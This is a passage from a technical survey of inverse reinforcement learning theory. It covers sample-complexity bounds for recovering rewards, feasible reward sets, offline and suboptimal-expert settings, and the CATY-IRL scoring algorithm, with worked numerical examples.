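Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The designer chooses the reference policy μ and the values g. For example, μ can put all its weight on an action whose reward is known, such as doing nothing, or it can weight all actions equally, which fixes the average reward in each state. Given μ and g, exactly one reward satisfies the equations and reproduces the expert's policy. The expert's choices alone determine only r/τ, so recovering the reward's scale requires knowing the temperature τ.

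The method, GenPQR, has two steps:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm u of its probabilities.
2. Use repeated regressions to estimate the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ × (the expected Q at the next state under μ). The reward is Q(s, a), minus its average under μ in that state, plus g(s).

The first step already produces a reward that explains the expert, because planning for u with the unpredictability bonus reproduces the expert's policy exactly. This reward can also be used to compare two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The second step matters when either of those changes, or when the designer wants to interpret individual rewards.

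The root-mean-square error of the estimated reward, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most

√C_μ · [error in Q + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) · error in u].

C_μ is the largest ratio between an action's probability under μ and under the expert. C is the product of C_μ and two similar ratios for states. One measures how well the recorded states cover the long-run distribution of μ, and the other how well that distribution covers the next states in the data. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes 16% of the time in every state, C_μ is about 6. If the expert takes it only 1% of the time, C_μ rises to 100, which increases the data requirement by a factor of about 250 when the state ratios are unchanged.

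Suppose the policy class has pseudo-dimension d_U and the class of Q-functions has pseudo-dimension d_F. For linear classes, this is the number of parameters. With M recorded transitions from the expert, the error is at most of order

(√(C_μC)/(1 − γ)) · [b + √(d_F/M) + √(d_U/(pM))],

up to logarithms. Here p is a lower limit on the true and estimated action probabilities, and b measures how badly the Q-function class represents the updates in step 2. More data does not reduce b. For a fixed statistical error, M grows in proportion to the dimensions of the two classes, so a full table with 65,536 entries needs about a thousand times as many transitions as a class with 64 parameters.

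The size of the reward class does not appear in this bound. Even if the reward is simple, the classes for the expert's policy and Q may need to be large, because both also depend on the dynamics. The factor 1/p also increases the data needed, and it becomes very large when the expert is nearly deterministic. In the choice of meals, estimating the difference in reward between muffin and soup with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 1,200 demonstrations if the expert eats the muffin 60% of the time and soup 10%. It takes about 10,000 if the expert eats soup only 1% of the time and the muffin still 60%.

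The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from observations of a single reference action. Both used 2,500 trajectories while the number of actions increased from 5 to 40, which reduced the observations of the reference action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The environment was synthetic and had deterministic transitions, so the experiments did not test either method with random transitions.

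### Linear rewards and maximum likelihood

If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, the learner can estimate the weights directly by maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) shows that when the expert's policy is known, maximum likelihood is the dual of finding the most random policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. The reward weights are the multipliers on the k matching constraints.

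*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a closely related estimator for a learner that knows the dynamics. The estimator chooses the weights under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable return, where return includes the bonus for unpredictability. In deterministic environments, this is the same as maximum likelihood. In random environments, the two can differ on finite data, and maximum likelihood can become a non-convex problem, while this estimator's problem remains convex.

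The error in the weights is measured as (ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w), where the matrix H describes how strongly behaviour responds to each change in the weights. In a deterministic environment with k features and a softmax expert whose reward is in the class, this error is of order τk/m, up to a factor of log(1/δ), once the number of demonstrations m is large enough. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is then about k/(2m) on average. With 64 features, 3,200 demonstrations give a divergence of about 0.01, and twice as many features would need twice as many demonstrations to reach the same divergence.

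Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can improve on order τk/m by more than a constant factor, even if it starts with approximate weights. No such lower bound is known for matching the expert's return, but recovering the reward means estimating another number for every additional feature. In random environments the upper bound can be larger than τk/m, and it is unknown whether an efficient algorithm can reach the lower bound.

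An individual weight can have a large error even when the error on this scale is small. If a feature's total hardly varies between demonstrations, errors in its weight count for little under H, and the estimate of that weight may be far off. The theorem assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour at least slightly, but the effect can be so small that the required number of demonstrations is impractical.

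Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, find the same dependence on k when people compare pairs of actions instead of demonstrating a task. With n comparisons, the squared error of maximum likelihood is of order (k + log(1/δ))/n, again on a scale that gives little weight to directions the data rarely cover. They also construct problems where acting greedily on the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. Lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered actions avoids this failure if the data cover the actions of a good policy.

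## How much data does it take to recover every reward that explains the expert?

Finding one explaining reward can take no environment samples at all. If the expert is deterministic and the reward may depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the expert's action in each state and −1 for every other action explains the expert under any dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio's problem was harder because their rewards depend only on the state. But this free reward contains no information beyond the policy itself. A designer who wants to choose later among all the explaining rewards needs the whole feasible reward set, and for tabular problems Metelli and colleagues prove that estimating it takes a number of environment samples of order

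H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

This is both an upper and a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all these samples go towards learning the dynamics.

### The form of an explaining reward

A reward table r explains the expert exactly when one can write it as

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′, V is zero after the last step, and the penalty c is never negative and is zero for every action the expert takes. V_h(s) is the future reward the expert expects from state s at step h. The penalty is the loss from taking action a once and then following the expert. The expert is optimal if no such deviation gains anything, which is the condition that c is non-negative.

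In the choice of meals, V is the muffin's reward, and the penalties are how far the rewards for cake and soup fall below it. For the reward (1, 0.9, −1), V is 1 and the penalties are 0.1 and 2.

For a deterministic expert, V contributes SH free numbers and c contributes S(A − 1)H, for a total of SAH, as many as in an arbitrary reward table. Knowing the policy therefore restricts the signs of the penalties but does not reduce the dimension of the set of rewards. The dimension falls only if the expert uses several actions in the same state, because each extra action fixes one penalty at zero.

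If the policy and the dynamics are known, the formula gives the exact feasible set without sampling, regardless of how many entries the table has. An error in the estimated dynamics changes the middle term. Suppose an action leads to the workshop with probability 0.51 but the learner estimates 0.49, and the workshop's future value is 10 higher than the hallway's. Keeping the same V and c then changes the reward for that action by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

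This gives a way to find, for each reward in the true set, a nearby one in the estimated set. The new reward keeps V and c but replaces the true dynamics with the estimated ones. If the largest change in any entry is e, some entries may fall outside the permitted range from −1 to 1, and dividing the whole table by 1 + e brings them back. The result still explains the expert under the estimated dynamics, and each entry differs from the original by at most 2e/(1 + e). This adjustment requires a class in which entries can move freely, so it can fail when the designer restricts the rewards further.

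### Measuring the distance between two sets

Metelli and colleagues compare the true and estimated sets by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The paper's PAC guarantee applies to the Hausdorff distance.

Both directions are necessary. If a learner returned every possible reward for the choice of meals, each true reward would have an exact match, but the returned reward (−1, 1, 1) would be at distance 1 from the nearest reward that explains eating the muffin. If it returned only the zero reward, its set would be correct, but the true reward (1, −1, −1) would be at distance 1 from it. The zero reward belongs to every feasible set, so two feasible sets are never more than 1 apart, and the guarantee is informative only for ε below 1.

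When the distance is at most ε, every reward that explains the expert has a counterpart in the estimated set, and planning with that counterpart loses at most 2Hε under the original reward.

### Why one reward is cheaper than all of them

Earlier theorems by Metelli, Ramponi and co-authors (2021) and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) set an easier target. According to Metelli and colleagues, these theorems compared the sets only at a pair of reference rewards, one from each set. Each set has to contain a reward close to the other set's reference, but the remaining rewards need no close match. With a generative model, uniform sampling meets this target with order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. Lindner and co-authors' method, which explores through episodes, has a bound of order H⁵SA/ε².

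In these older bounds, ε is an error in expected return, which can be H times as large as an error in one entry. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the whole-set bound is of order H²SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε². Dividing the permitted entry error by H, to match the older bounds, changes H² to H⁴. With 1/(1 − γ) in place of H, the whole-set bound then differs from the 2021 bound only by the factor (S + log(1/δ)), so recovering the whole set adds a factor of about S.

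This factor arises because a guarantee for the whole set must cover rewards chosen after the samples are drawn. If the reward is fixed in advance, V is a fixed function, and the learner only has to estimate its average over next states. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of that estimate, and the bound does not depend on the number of next states. A guarantee for the whole set must also hold for the reward whose V is high where the learner has overestimated the probabilities and low where it has underestimated them. The error for this reward is proportional to the total absolute error of the estimated distribution.

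With 100 equally likely next states and 10,000 draws, the average of a fixed function that is +1 on half of the states and −1 on the other half is typically off by about 0.008. The absolute errors in the estimated next-state probabilities add up to about 0.08, and reducing that total to 0.008 takes 100 times as many draws. The uniform deviation was large for arbitrary tables for the same reason.

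A short calculation turns this into a sample count. With n₀ draws for a given state, action and step, the expected total absolute error is at most √(S/n₀), and McDiarmid's inequality with a union bound adds √(2 log(SAH/δ)/n₀). The distance between the sets is at most 2H times the largest total error, so it is enough to have

n₀ ≥ (4H²/ε²) · (√S + √(2 log(SAH/δ)))².

The table below gives n₀ for A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The row for a single reward uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

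| What has to be accurate | S = 100 | S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward fixed in advance | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| Every reward, at most 4 possible next states | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |
| Every reward, any next state possible | 8.7 million | 446 million |

The middle row replaces S under the square root with the number of possible next states, since only their estimated probabilities can be wrong. In a gridworld, where an agent can reach only neighbouring cells in one step, recovering every reward takes less than twice as many samples as recovering one. The extra factor of S therefore comes from transitions that can lead to many different states, which many practical problems do not have.

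Each entry is a count per state, action and step, so the totals are 4,000 times larger for 100 states and 400,000 times larger for 10,000 states. This multiplier, SAH, is both the number of entries in the reward table and the number of transition distributions the learner has to estimate. The two numbers differ when the dynamics are the same at every step but the reward can still vary from step to step. The reward table then still has SAH entries, but the learner has only SA distributions to estimate, and both the upper and the lower bound fall by a factor of H. This suggests that the data needed grows with the number of unknown distributions, not the number of reward parameters.

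### Uniform sampling

In each round, the algorithm that Metelli and colleagues analyse draws one next state for every combination of state, action and step, updates its estimate of the dynamics, and computes a bound on the error of each estimated distribution. It stops when all of these bounds guarantee an accuracy of ε, so the number of samples does not have to be fixed in advance. It then returns the feasible set for the estimated dynamics.

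The bound on each distribution uses the KL divergence between the estimated and true probabilities. With high probability, after n₀ draws this divergence is at most

[log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n₀/(S − 1)))]/n₀

at every round simultaneously. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on the total absolute error. In this form the number of states and the confidence term add up, whereas a cruder bound on the absolute error would multiply them and give S log(1/δ).

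Take 100 states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm stops once

n₀ ≥ (8H²/ε²) · [log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n₀/(S − 1)))].

The factor in front is 80,000. The solution is about 120 million draws for each of the 4,000 combinations, or 480 billion environment samples in total. The theorem's closed formula gives about 350 billion because it understates the logarithm. If the dynamics are the same at every step, pooling the samples reduces the total to about 48 billion.

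The result is accurate to 0.1 per entry, which still allows a planning loss of up to 2 when returns range from −10 to 10. Fixing the number of draws in advance, as in the table, takes 35 billion samples for the same guarantee. The algorithm needs more partly because its bounds must hold at every round. Neither sample size is practical for a problem this small, and both allow for the worst possible dynamics.

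### Telling apart exponentially many environments

The lower bound shows that, in the worst case, the factor S remains however the learner chooses its samples. The hard problems resemble Komanduru and Honorio's. The expert's action leads to each of K next states with probability 1/K, where K is about S/2, and the agent then stays there. Every other action reaches half of the next states with probability (1 + t)/K and the other half with probability (1 − t)/K, where the tilt t is small. The learner does not know which states are in which half.

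The pattern determines which rewards explain the expert. Suppose 100 steps remain, t is 0.01, and some reward is −1 per step in the states an alternative action favours and +1 in the others. Taking that action then lowers future reward by 1, so the expert's action can remain optimal even if its immediate reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Now suppose the learner's pattern mislabels half of the next states. Under that pattern, the alternative action doesn't lower future reward, so this reward no longer explains the expert. The closest reward that does explain the expert differs from it by 0.4 in some entry.

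Metelli and colleagues show that at least 2^(K/5) patterns differ from one another in a constant fraction of the next states. With 98 states, K is 48, so there are at least 2^(48/5), or about 780, such patterns. Each draw gives at most 2t² nats of information about which pattern is real, or 0.0002 in the example. By Fano's inequality, a learner that identifies the right pattern half the time needs about 13,000 draws from that one action, in one state and at one step.

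Identifying one of 2^(K/5) patterns takes an amount of information proportional to S, and therefore order S/t² draws. A tilt t of order ε/H is enough to move the feasible sets more than ε apart, so each pattern takes order SH²/ε² draws. The patterns for different states, actions and steps are unrelated, so the learner has to identify about SAH of them separately, which takes order H³S²A/ε² draws in total.

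The confidence term comes from a simpler family, in which a single action at a single state and step may be slightly more likely than the others to reach a favourable state. To detect this with error probability at most δ, the learner must sample each combination of state, action and step on the order of H² log(1/δ)/ε² times. Reward-free exploration, which collects samples good enough to plan for any reward revealed afterwards, has bounds with the same two terms.

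The upper and lower bounds match only in their order. With the constants printed in the theorems, they differ by a factor of several hundred thousand for problems with 100 states. The actual gap is wider, because the arithmetic in the lower bound's proof gives a constant for the S² term more than a hundred times smaller than the theorem states. That part of the proof also assumes at least 131 steps, although the theorem is stated for 12 or more.

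### When the expert's policy is unknown

A learner that does not know the expert's policy must also learn which actions the expert takes. If the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it in any state, one query per state and step is enough. The example with 100 states needs 1,000 such queries, compared with billions of environment samples.

An expert who randomises between equally good actions takes more work. The formula for explaining rewards depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often, so the learner needs to see each of them once. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert takes every action it uses with probability at least π_min. The chance that n₀ queries in a state all miss such an action is at most (1 − π_min)^n₀. Their lower bound on the number of expert queries is

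(SH/8) · log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)),

and uniform sampling matches it up to logarithms. With π_min = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the lower bound is about 3,600 queries and the upper bound about 215,000. With π_min = 0.01, both are at least ten times larger.

The accuracy ε does not appear, because missing even one of the expert's actions causes a large error. If the expert uses two actions in a state, they must be equally good. If the learner has seen only one of them, its estimated set includes a reward function that gives 1 to that action and −1 to the other. If both actions have the same consequences, the nearest reward function that treats them as equally good is at distance 1. More accurate estimates of the dynamics cannot remove this error.

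The problem is therefore unlearnable if the expert might take an action with arbitrarily small probability. This sensitivity to rare actions is also a practical weakness when the expert is a person, because a single slip counts as proof that the mistaken action is as good as the intended one. If the expert occasionally tries every action, the only rewards left are those under which all actions are equally good. The softmax model avoids this by treating an action's rarity as evidence that it is worse.

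### When the learner cannot choose what to sample

Outside a simulator, a learner can rarely choose which states and actions to query. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study a learner with two fixed sets of trajectories. One set contains m demonstrations from a deterministic expert. The other contains n episodes from a second policy, the behavioural policy, whose actions include the expert's in every state the expert visits.

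They begin by relaxing the definition of a reward that explains the expert. The usual definition requires the expert to be optimal even in states it never reaches. Theirs only requires the expert to earn the highest possible return from its starting state, which admits more rewards and removes the need to know the expert's action in unvisited states.

A further obstacle is that we can't tell whether a deviation would earn more reward than the expert's action without knowing where it leads. Suppose an agent can stay in a hall, as the expert does, or open a door that nobody opens in the data. A candidate reward gives 0.5 for the hall at the next step, 1 for the attic and 0 for the cellar. Under this reward, the expert is making a mistake if the door leads to the attic and acting optimally if it leads to the cellar. No number of further episodes from the same two policies will show where the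 door leads.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets that enclose the feasible set:

- The subset contains the rewards that explain the expert under every possible destination of the unseen actions. If the attic paid only 0.4, the reward above would belong to it.
- The superset contains the rewards that explain the expert under at least one possible destination. The original reward belongs here but not in the subset. A reward that also paid 1 for opening the door itself would belong to neither.

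They prove that these are the tightest such sets that can be learned from the data. The gap between them closes only if the behavioural policy tries more actions, so more data from the same policy won't close it. The free reward from the start of this section, 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, is always in the subset.

The two budgets behave very differently. The number of demonstrations m is of order log(1/δ)/ρ, up to logarithms, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state that it visits at all at a given step. For ρ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000. It does not depend on ε, since one visit reveals a deterministic expert's action. The leading term in the number of behavioural episodes n is of order

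H³Z · log(1/δ) · (log(1/δ) + S_max)/ε²,

where Z counts the combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. A further term, of order log(1/δ) divided by the policy's smallest visit probability, ensures that the data include everything the policy can reach.

Here ε measures the error summed over H steps, with errors in the recorded region weighted by how often the behavioural policy visits each pair. If the policy reaches every pair and the permitted error is ε per step, or Hε in total, the bound is of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) · log(1/δ)/ε² transitions. This is the same order as with a generative model, apart from one logarithm, but the guarantee is weaker for rarely visited pairs. If every entry has to be accurate, H/ρ_b replaces Z, where ρ_b is the behavioural policy's smallest visit probability,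 so a single rarely visited pair can determine how many transitions are needed.

When all the data come from the expert, the bound no longer depends on the number of actions. This reduction is misleading because expert data contain no information about where other actions lead, so the subset and the superset can be very far apart.

Neither set can be listed in full, but an algorithm can check whether a given reward belongs to it in on the order of HS²A steps, or about 400,000 in the example with 100 states. With finite data, the estimated subset may still include rewards that do not explain the expert. PIRLO, a more cautious version of the algorithm, accounts for every model of the dynamics that is plausible given the data. With high probability, its subset then contains only rewards that explain the expert and its superset contains all such rewards, but this takes more data.

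### Adding less skilled experts

Observing more experts can narrow the feasible set even if the additional experts are not optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a racing team that observes test drivers and trainees as well as professionals. They assume that one expert is optimal and that, for each of the others, the designer knows a limit ξ on how much less return it gets than the optimal expert from any state.

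Suppose a second diner eats the cake and is known to lose at most 0.1 by doing so. The cake's reward must then be within 0.1 of the muffin's, but the soup's can still be anything up to the muffin's. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, observing the optimal expert rules out half of all possible reward pairs. Adding a second expert who takes the other action with ξ = 0.1 leaves 9.5% of all pairs.

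In the formula for explaining rewards, each additional expert's expected total discounted penalty, from any starting state, must be at most ξ. This limits the penalties only for actions that the additional expert takes and the optimal expert does not. An additional expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if ξ is as large as the largest possible return. The most informative additional expert behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well.

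A smaller set does not take less data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem with additional experts is statistically harder than the problem with one, and that uniform sampling is minimax optimal when the additional experts perform close enough to the optimal one. One likely reason is that the upper limits depend on how often an additional expert takes each action, whereas the learner only needs to know which actions the optimal expert takes. The learner also relies on the designer's value of ξ. If this value is too low, the true reward may fall outside the set, and no amount of data will correct this.

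## Does a low-dimensional reward class make the set of explaining rewards cheaper to learn?

Learning the feasible set of rewards can take a lot of data even when the reward class is low-dimensional, if the learner must also find out what the expert does. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues proved that it can take on the order of one observation of the expert per state, even when the reward has a single free parameter. A low-dimensional class does save data if the learner scores candidate rewards instead of estimating the exact set.

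### One parameter, one query per state

The proof uses a one-step problem with two actions. Suppose a diner visits S restaurants and chooses a muffin or a soup in each. Every reward in the class assigns the muffin the same value θ, between −1 and 1, in all restaurants and assigns the soup 0. There is one feature, so d = 1, and there are no transitions to learn because the problem has only one step.

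If the diner eats the muffin everywhere, the feasible set is every θ from 0 to 1. If the diner eats the soup in just one restaurant, that choice requires θ to be at most 0 while the choices elsewhere require it to be at least 0, so only θ = 0 remains. The two sets are distance 1 apart. A learner with ε below 1/2 must therefore tell these diners apart, which it can do only by querying the one restaurant where their choices differ.

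Allowing a small chance of failure hardly reduces the number of queries needed. With δ = 0.05, a learner that has seen only muffins must return the interval at least 95% of the time, because the diner may have no exception. If the learner queries a fraction q of the restaurants, there is at least one restaurant where it would miss an exception and return the wrong set with probability at least 0.95(1 − q). Keeping this probability below 0.05 takes about 15,500 queries for 16,384 restaurants.

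In the 2025 version, Lazzati and colleagues show that the result does not depend on how one measures the distance between sets, and that it also applies to models that generalize linear MDPs. Many of these models allow efficient planning from samples when the reward is given, so estimating the feasible set requires stronger assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The 2025 version also extends the theorem to experts who are known to lose between L and U compared with the best policy, for any U below 1. This extension is weaker than it looks because it depends on the requirement that the algorithm succeed at every accuracy, however fine. Suppose the designer allows a loss of up to 0.1 and the 16,384 restaurants are equally likely. The feasible values of θ then run from −0.1 to 1 for the diner with no exception, and from −0.100006 to 1 for the diner with one. These ranges are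 so close that at ε = 0.01, this pair of diners no longer forces the learner to query every restaurant.

Smoothness assumptions reduce the data needed only if they concern the expert's choices. Lazzati and colleagues first assume that each action has similar features in nearby states. The restaurant example already satisfies this, so the bound stays at order S. They then assume that the expert's chosen actions have similar features in nearby states, which rules out isolated exceptions. Suppose the restaurants line a 10-kilometre road and the diner never changes meals between two restaurants less than half a kilometre apart. About 20 well-spaced queries then reveal the whole policy, however many restaurants there are.

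### When the learner knows the expert's policy

A learner that already knows the expert's policy, and which states the expert visits, needs only environment samples. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can estimate the feasible set of a linear MDP from a number of episodes of order

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The number of states does not appear in the bound. The learner explores, fits the transition probabilities by least squares, and returns the linear rewards that explain the expert's behavior under the fitted dynamics. Here ε limits the total reward error over an episode, under the policy that makes this error largest.

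The proof adjusts each explaining reward to compensate for errors in the dynamics, as in the tabular case. The adjusted reward could fall outside a restricted class. This does not happen in a linear MDP, because the adjustment is the difference between two average next-state values, both linear in the features. The adjusted weights can exceed the usual limit on their length, so the proof drops that limit and rescales the distance between rewards instead.

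The learner's estimates must be accurate for every value function that a linear reward can produce. The logarithm of the covering number of these functions is at most d log(1 + 4H√d/η) at resolution η. With d = 64 features, H = 10 steps and η = 0.1, this bound is about 520. For arbitrary value functions on 16,384 states, the logarithm is of order 75,000.

The stated bound on the number of episodes omits a term of order H⁶d^{9/2}/ε that appears in the proof. With d = 64 features, H = 10 steps and ε = 1, the main term is about 430 million episodes and the omitted term about 130 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The main term dominates only when ε is below about 0.000003. At ε = 1, an older exploration method has a smaller bound, of order H⁶d³/ε², or about 260 billion episodes. The quoted d² growth is therefore a poor guide to the number of episodes needed at practical accuracies.

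### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

Lazzati and colleagues propose estimating each reward's non-compatibility, which is how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return under that reward. In the restaurant example, the reward with θ = 1 has non-compatibility 0 if the diner always eats the muffin. A single exception among S equally likely restaurants raises it only to 1/S. A learner that misses the exception therefore estimates the non-compatibility almost correctly, although its estimate of the feasible set would be completely wrong.

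In the original choice of meals, the rewards (0.99, 1, 0) and (0.99, 0, 1) both score 0.01, although the first ranks cake highest and the second ranks soup highest. The expert only ever eats the muffin, so the score cannot distinguish them. Scoring therefore removes the sharp boundary between rewards that explain the expert exactly and rewards that nearly do, but it does not resolve the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

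The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated score of every reward in the class is within ε of its true score. When this holds, a learner that accepts all rewards with an estimated score of at most ε accepts every reward in the feasible set and none with a true score above 2ε. With ε = 0.05, it rejects (0, 1, 0), which scores 1, but may accept or reject (0.99, 1, 0). The designer can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which kind of mistake matters more.

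Scores also depend on the scale of the reward. The reward (0, 0.01, 0) scores 0.01, the same as (0.99, 1, 0), although it gives the muffin no value at all. Scores are comparable only between rewards of the same scale. Dividing the expert's return by the best return removes the dependence on scale, but the ratio changes when one adds a constant to every reward. Lazzati and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by either rescaling or adding a constant can only show which of two returns is larger, not by how much.

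### The two phases of CATY-IRL

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, separates the collection of environment samples from the scoring of rewards.

In the exploration phase, the learner runs episodes and records the transitions, without using the demonstrations. If the problem is tabular and the class has only a few rewards, it explores separately for each one, with a method that looks for the best policy under that reward. For a larger class, it uses reward-free exploration.

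In the classification phase, the learner receives one reward r and a threshold, and collects no more data. It then takes these steps:

1. Average the total of r along the demonstrations, which estimates the expert's return.
2. Use the recorded transitions to estimate the best achievable return under r.
3. Subtract the expert's estimated return from the best one.
4. Accept r if the difference is at most the threshold.

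If each return is accurate to ε/2, the score is accurate to ε. Suppose the demonstrations average 7.9 under a candidate reward and planning gives a best return of 8.1. The estimated score is 8.1 − 7.9 = 0.2, so a learner with a threshold of 0.3 accepts the reward.

The 2025 version handles suboptimal experts by changing only the third step. If the expert's loss is known to be between 1 and 2, and the estimated loss under r is 2.3, then r scores 0.3, the distance from the estimate to that range. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same sample bounds for optimal and suboptimal experts.

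These are the bounds in the 2025 version, up to logarithmic factors.

| Dynamics | Rewards to score | Demonstrations m | Episodes n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | N rewards, N small | H² log(N/δ)/ε² | H³SA · N log(N/δ)/ε² |
| Tabular | All tables | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Tabular | All linear in d features | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear MDP | All linear in d features | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

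### Demonstrations grow with the reward class

Apart from the confidence term, the number of demonstrations for each infinite class is H² times the number of free reward parameters. Tabular rewards have SAH free parameters, and linear rewards whose weights may change from step to step have dH.

For tables, the proof uses the fact that the error in the expert's estimated return is linear in the reward. The error is therefore largest at a corner of the class, where every entry is 1 or −1. There are 2^(SAH) corners, and a union bound over them puts SAH in the exponent. For P parameters, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

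m ≥ (8H²/ε²) · (P log 2 + log(4/δ)).

The printed proof has 2 in place of 8. The 2 would be correct if returns spanned a range of H, but rewards between −1 and 1 give returns a range of 2H. The proof also multiplies P by the confidence term instead of adding them.

The corner argument also works for block features, because each weight is the reward of one block. For general linear features, the corners can lie far outside the set of permitted rewards, but the earlier covering argument for infinite classes gives a bound of the same order, up to a logarithmic factor.

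One can also add up the errors in the occupancy measure directly, as in the earlier comparison of reward classes. The table below compares both methods for 100 states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Rewards to score | Parameters | Counting corners | Adding up visit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | – | 3,500 | – |
| Five block features | 50 | 31,000 | 9,800 |
| All tables | 4,000 | 2.2 million | 206,000 |

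As noted earlier, adding up visit errors removes one factor of H. Letting the reward change from step to step therefore gives it H times as many parameters but doesn't require H times as many demonstrations. The number of weights or entries at a single step is a better guide to the data needed than the full parameter count.

### One reward against all rewards

Lazzati and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of episodes needed in tabular problems. In the worst case, scoring a single reward takes at least order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, and scoring all reward tables takes at least order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε². CATY-IRL matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3 and S + log(1/δ) is about 103, so scoring all tables takes about 34 times as many episodes as scoring one. CATY-IRL explores without using the demonstrations, so using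 them to guide exploration cannot improve the worst-case order.

A similar construction gives the same lower bound for reward-free exploration. The best earlier lower bound had S/H in place of S. With S = 100 states and H = 100 steps, S/H is 1, so the earlier bound did not settle whether planning for every reward was much harder than planning for one. The new lower bound matches the upper bound of an existing algorithm, RF-Express. In tabular problems, exploring enough to score every reward therefore takes as many episodes, up to logarithmic factors, as exploring enough to plan for every reward.

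For arbitrary reward tables, scoring rewards saves little data over estimating the feasible set. An error of ε/H in each reward entry keeps errors in return at order ε, and at that accuracy the tabular feasible-set bound is of order H⁵SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² transitions. CATY-IRL's bound, converted from episodes to transitions by multiplying by H, is of order H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε². This is smaller by a factor of H, but both bounds contain the extra factor of S.

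### Between one reward and all rewards

The 2024 version gave CATY-IRL's smaller bound only for a constant number of rewards. The 2025 version includes a factor of N log(N/δ) for N rewards. Exploring separately for each reward has the smaller bound as long as N log(N/δ) is at most S + log(1/δ). Ignoring constants, this holds at δ = 0.05 for up to 17 rewards with 100 states and up to about 1,580 rewards with 16,384 states.

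The factor N comes from exploring anew for each reward. If the same samples serve all the rewards, the dependence on N can be logarithmic. Consider a learner with a generative model that takes n₀ draws for each state, action and step, and then plans in the estimated dynamics. Its error in the best return under a reward is at most the sum, over steps, of its largest error in the average next-state value. The value function in this sum is the true optimal one for that reward, so it does not depend on the samples. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then show that all N best returns are accurate to ε if

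n₀ ≥ (H⁴/(2ε²)) · log(2NSAH/δ).

The learner doesn't need to know the rewards in advance, as long as nobody chooses them after looking at the samples. The power of H is higher than in the published bounds because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the variance of the returns.

A covering argument extends this to a class with few parameters. The next table uses ten steps, four actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The block features have weights between −1 and 1. The calculation allots half of the permitted error to replacing each reward with its nearest neighbour in the cover. For the class of all rewards, it uses the total error in the estimated transition probabilities instead of a cover.

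| Rewards whose best return must be accurate | n₀ for S = 100 | n₀ for S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 60,000 | 83,000 |
| 1,000 rewards | 94,000 | 117,000 |
| Five block features, constant weights | 610,000 | 700,000 |
| Five block features, weights vary by step | 3.9 million | 4.0 million |
| Every reward | 540,000 | 28 million |

With 100 states, the covering argument does not reduce the number of draws needed for the two infinite feature classes, because the bound for arbitrary rewards is already smaller. With 10,000 states, five constant weights need about 40 times fewer draws than arbitrary rewards, and weights that vary by step need about seven times fewer. A low-dimensional reward class can therefore reduce the environment samples needed even when the dynamics have no structure. CATY-IRL's theorem does not show this reduction, because its bound on episodes is the same for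 linear rewards as for arbitrary tabular rewards.

The reduction in draws also requires actions that can lead to many different states. With 10,000 states and at most four possible next states per action, handling all rewards at once takes about 146,000 draws, which is fewer than the covering bound for five weights.

### Measuring the class by its value functions

Zhao and colleagues handle the cases between one reward and all rewards differently. They write each explaining reward in terms of a value function V and a table of penalties for actions the expert does not take, as in the formula for the feasible set. The designer chooses a set Θ of such pairs, and the learner must be accurate for all of them. They measure the size of Θ by the covering number of its value functions alone. The logarithm of this number can be far below the general upper bound of order S log(H/ε) if Θ is a short list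 or its value functions lie in a low-dimensional space.

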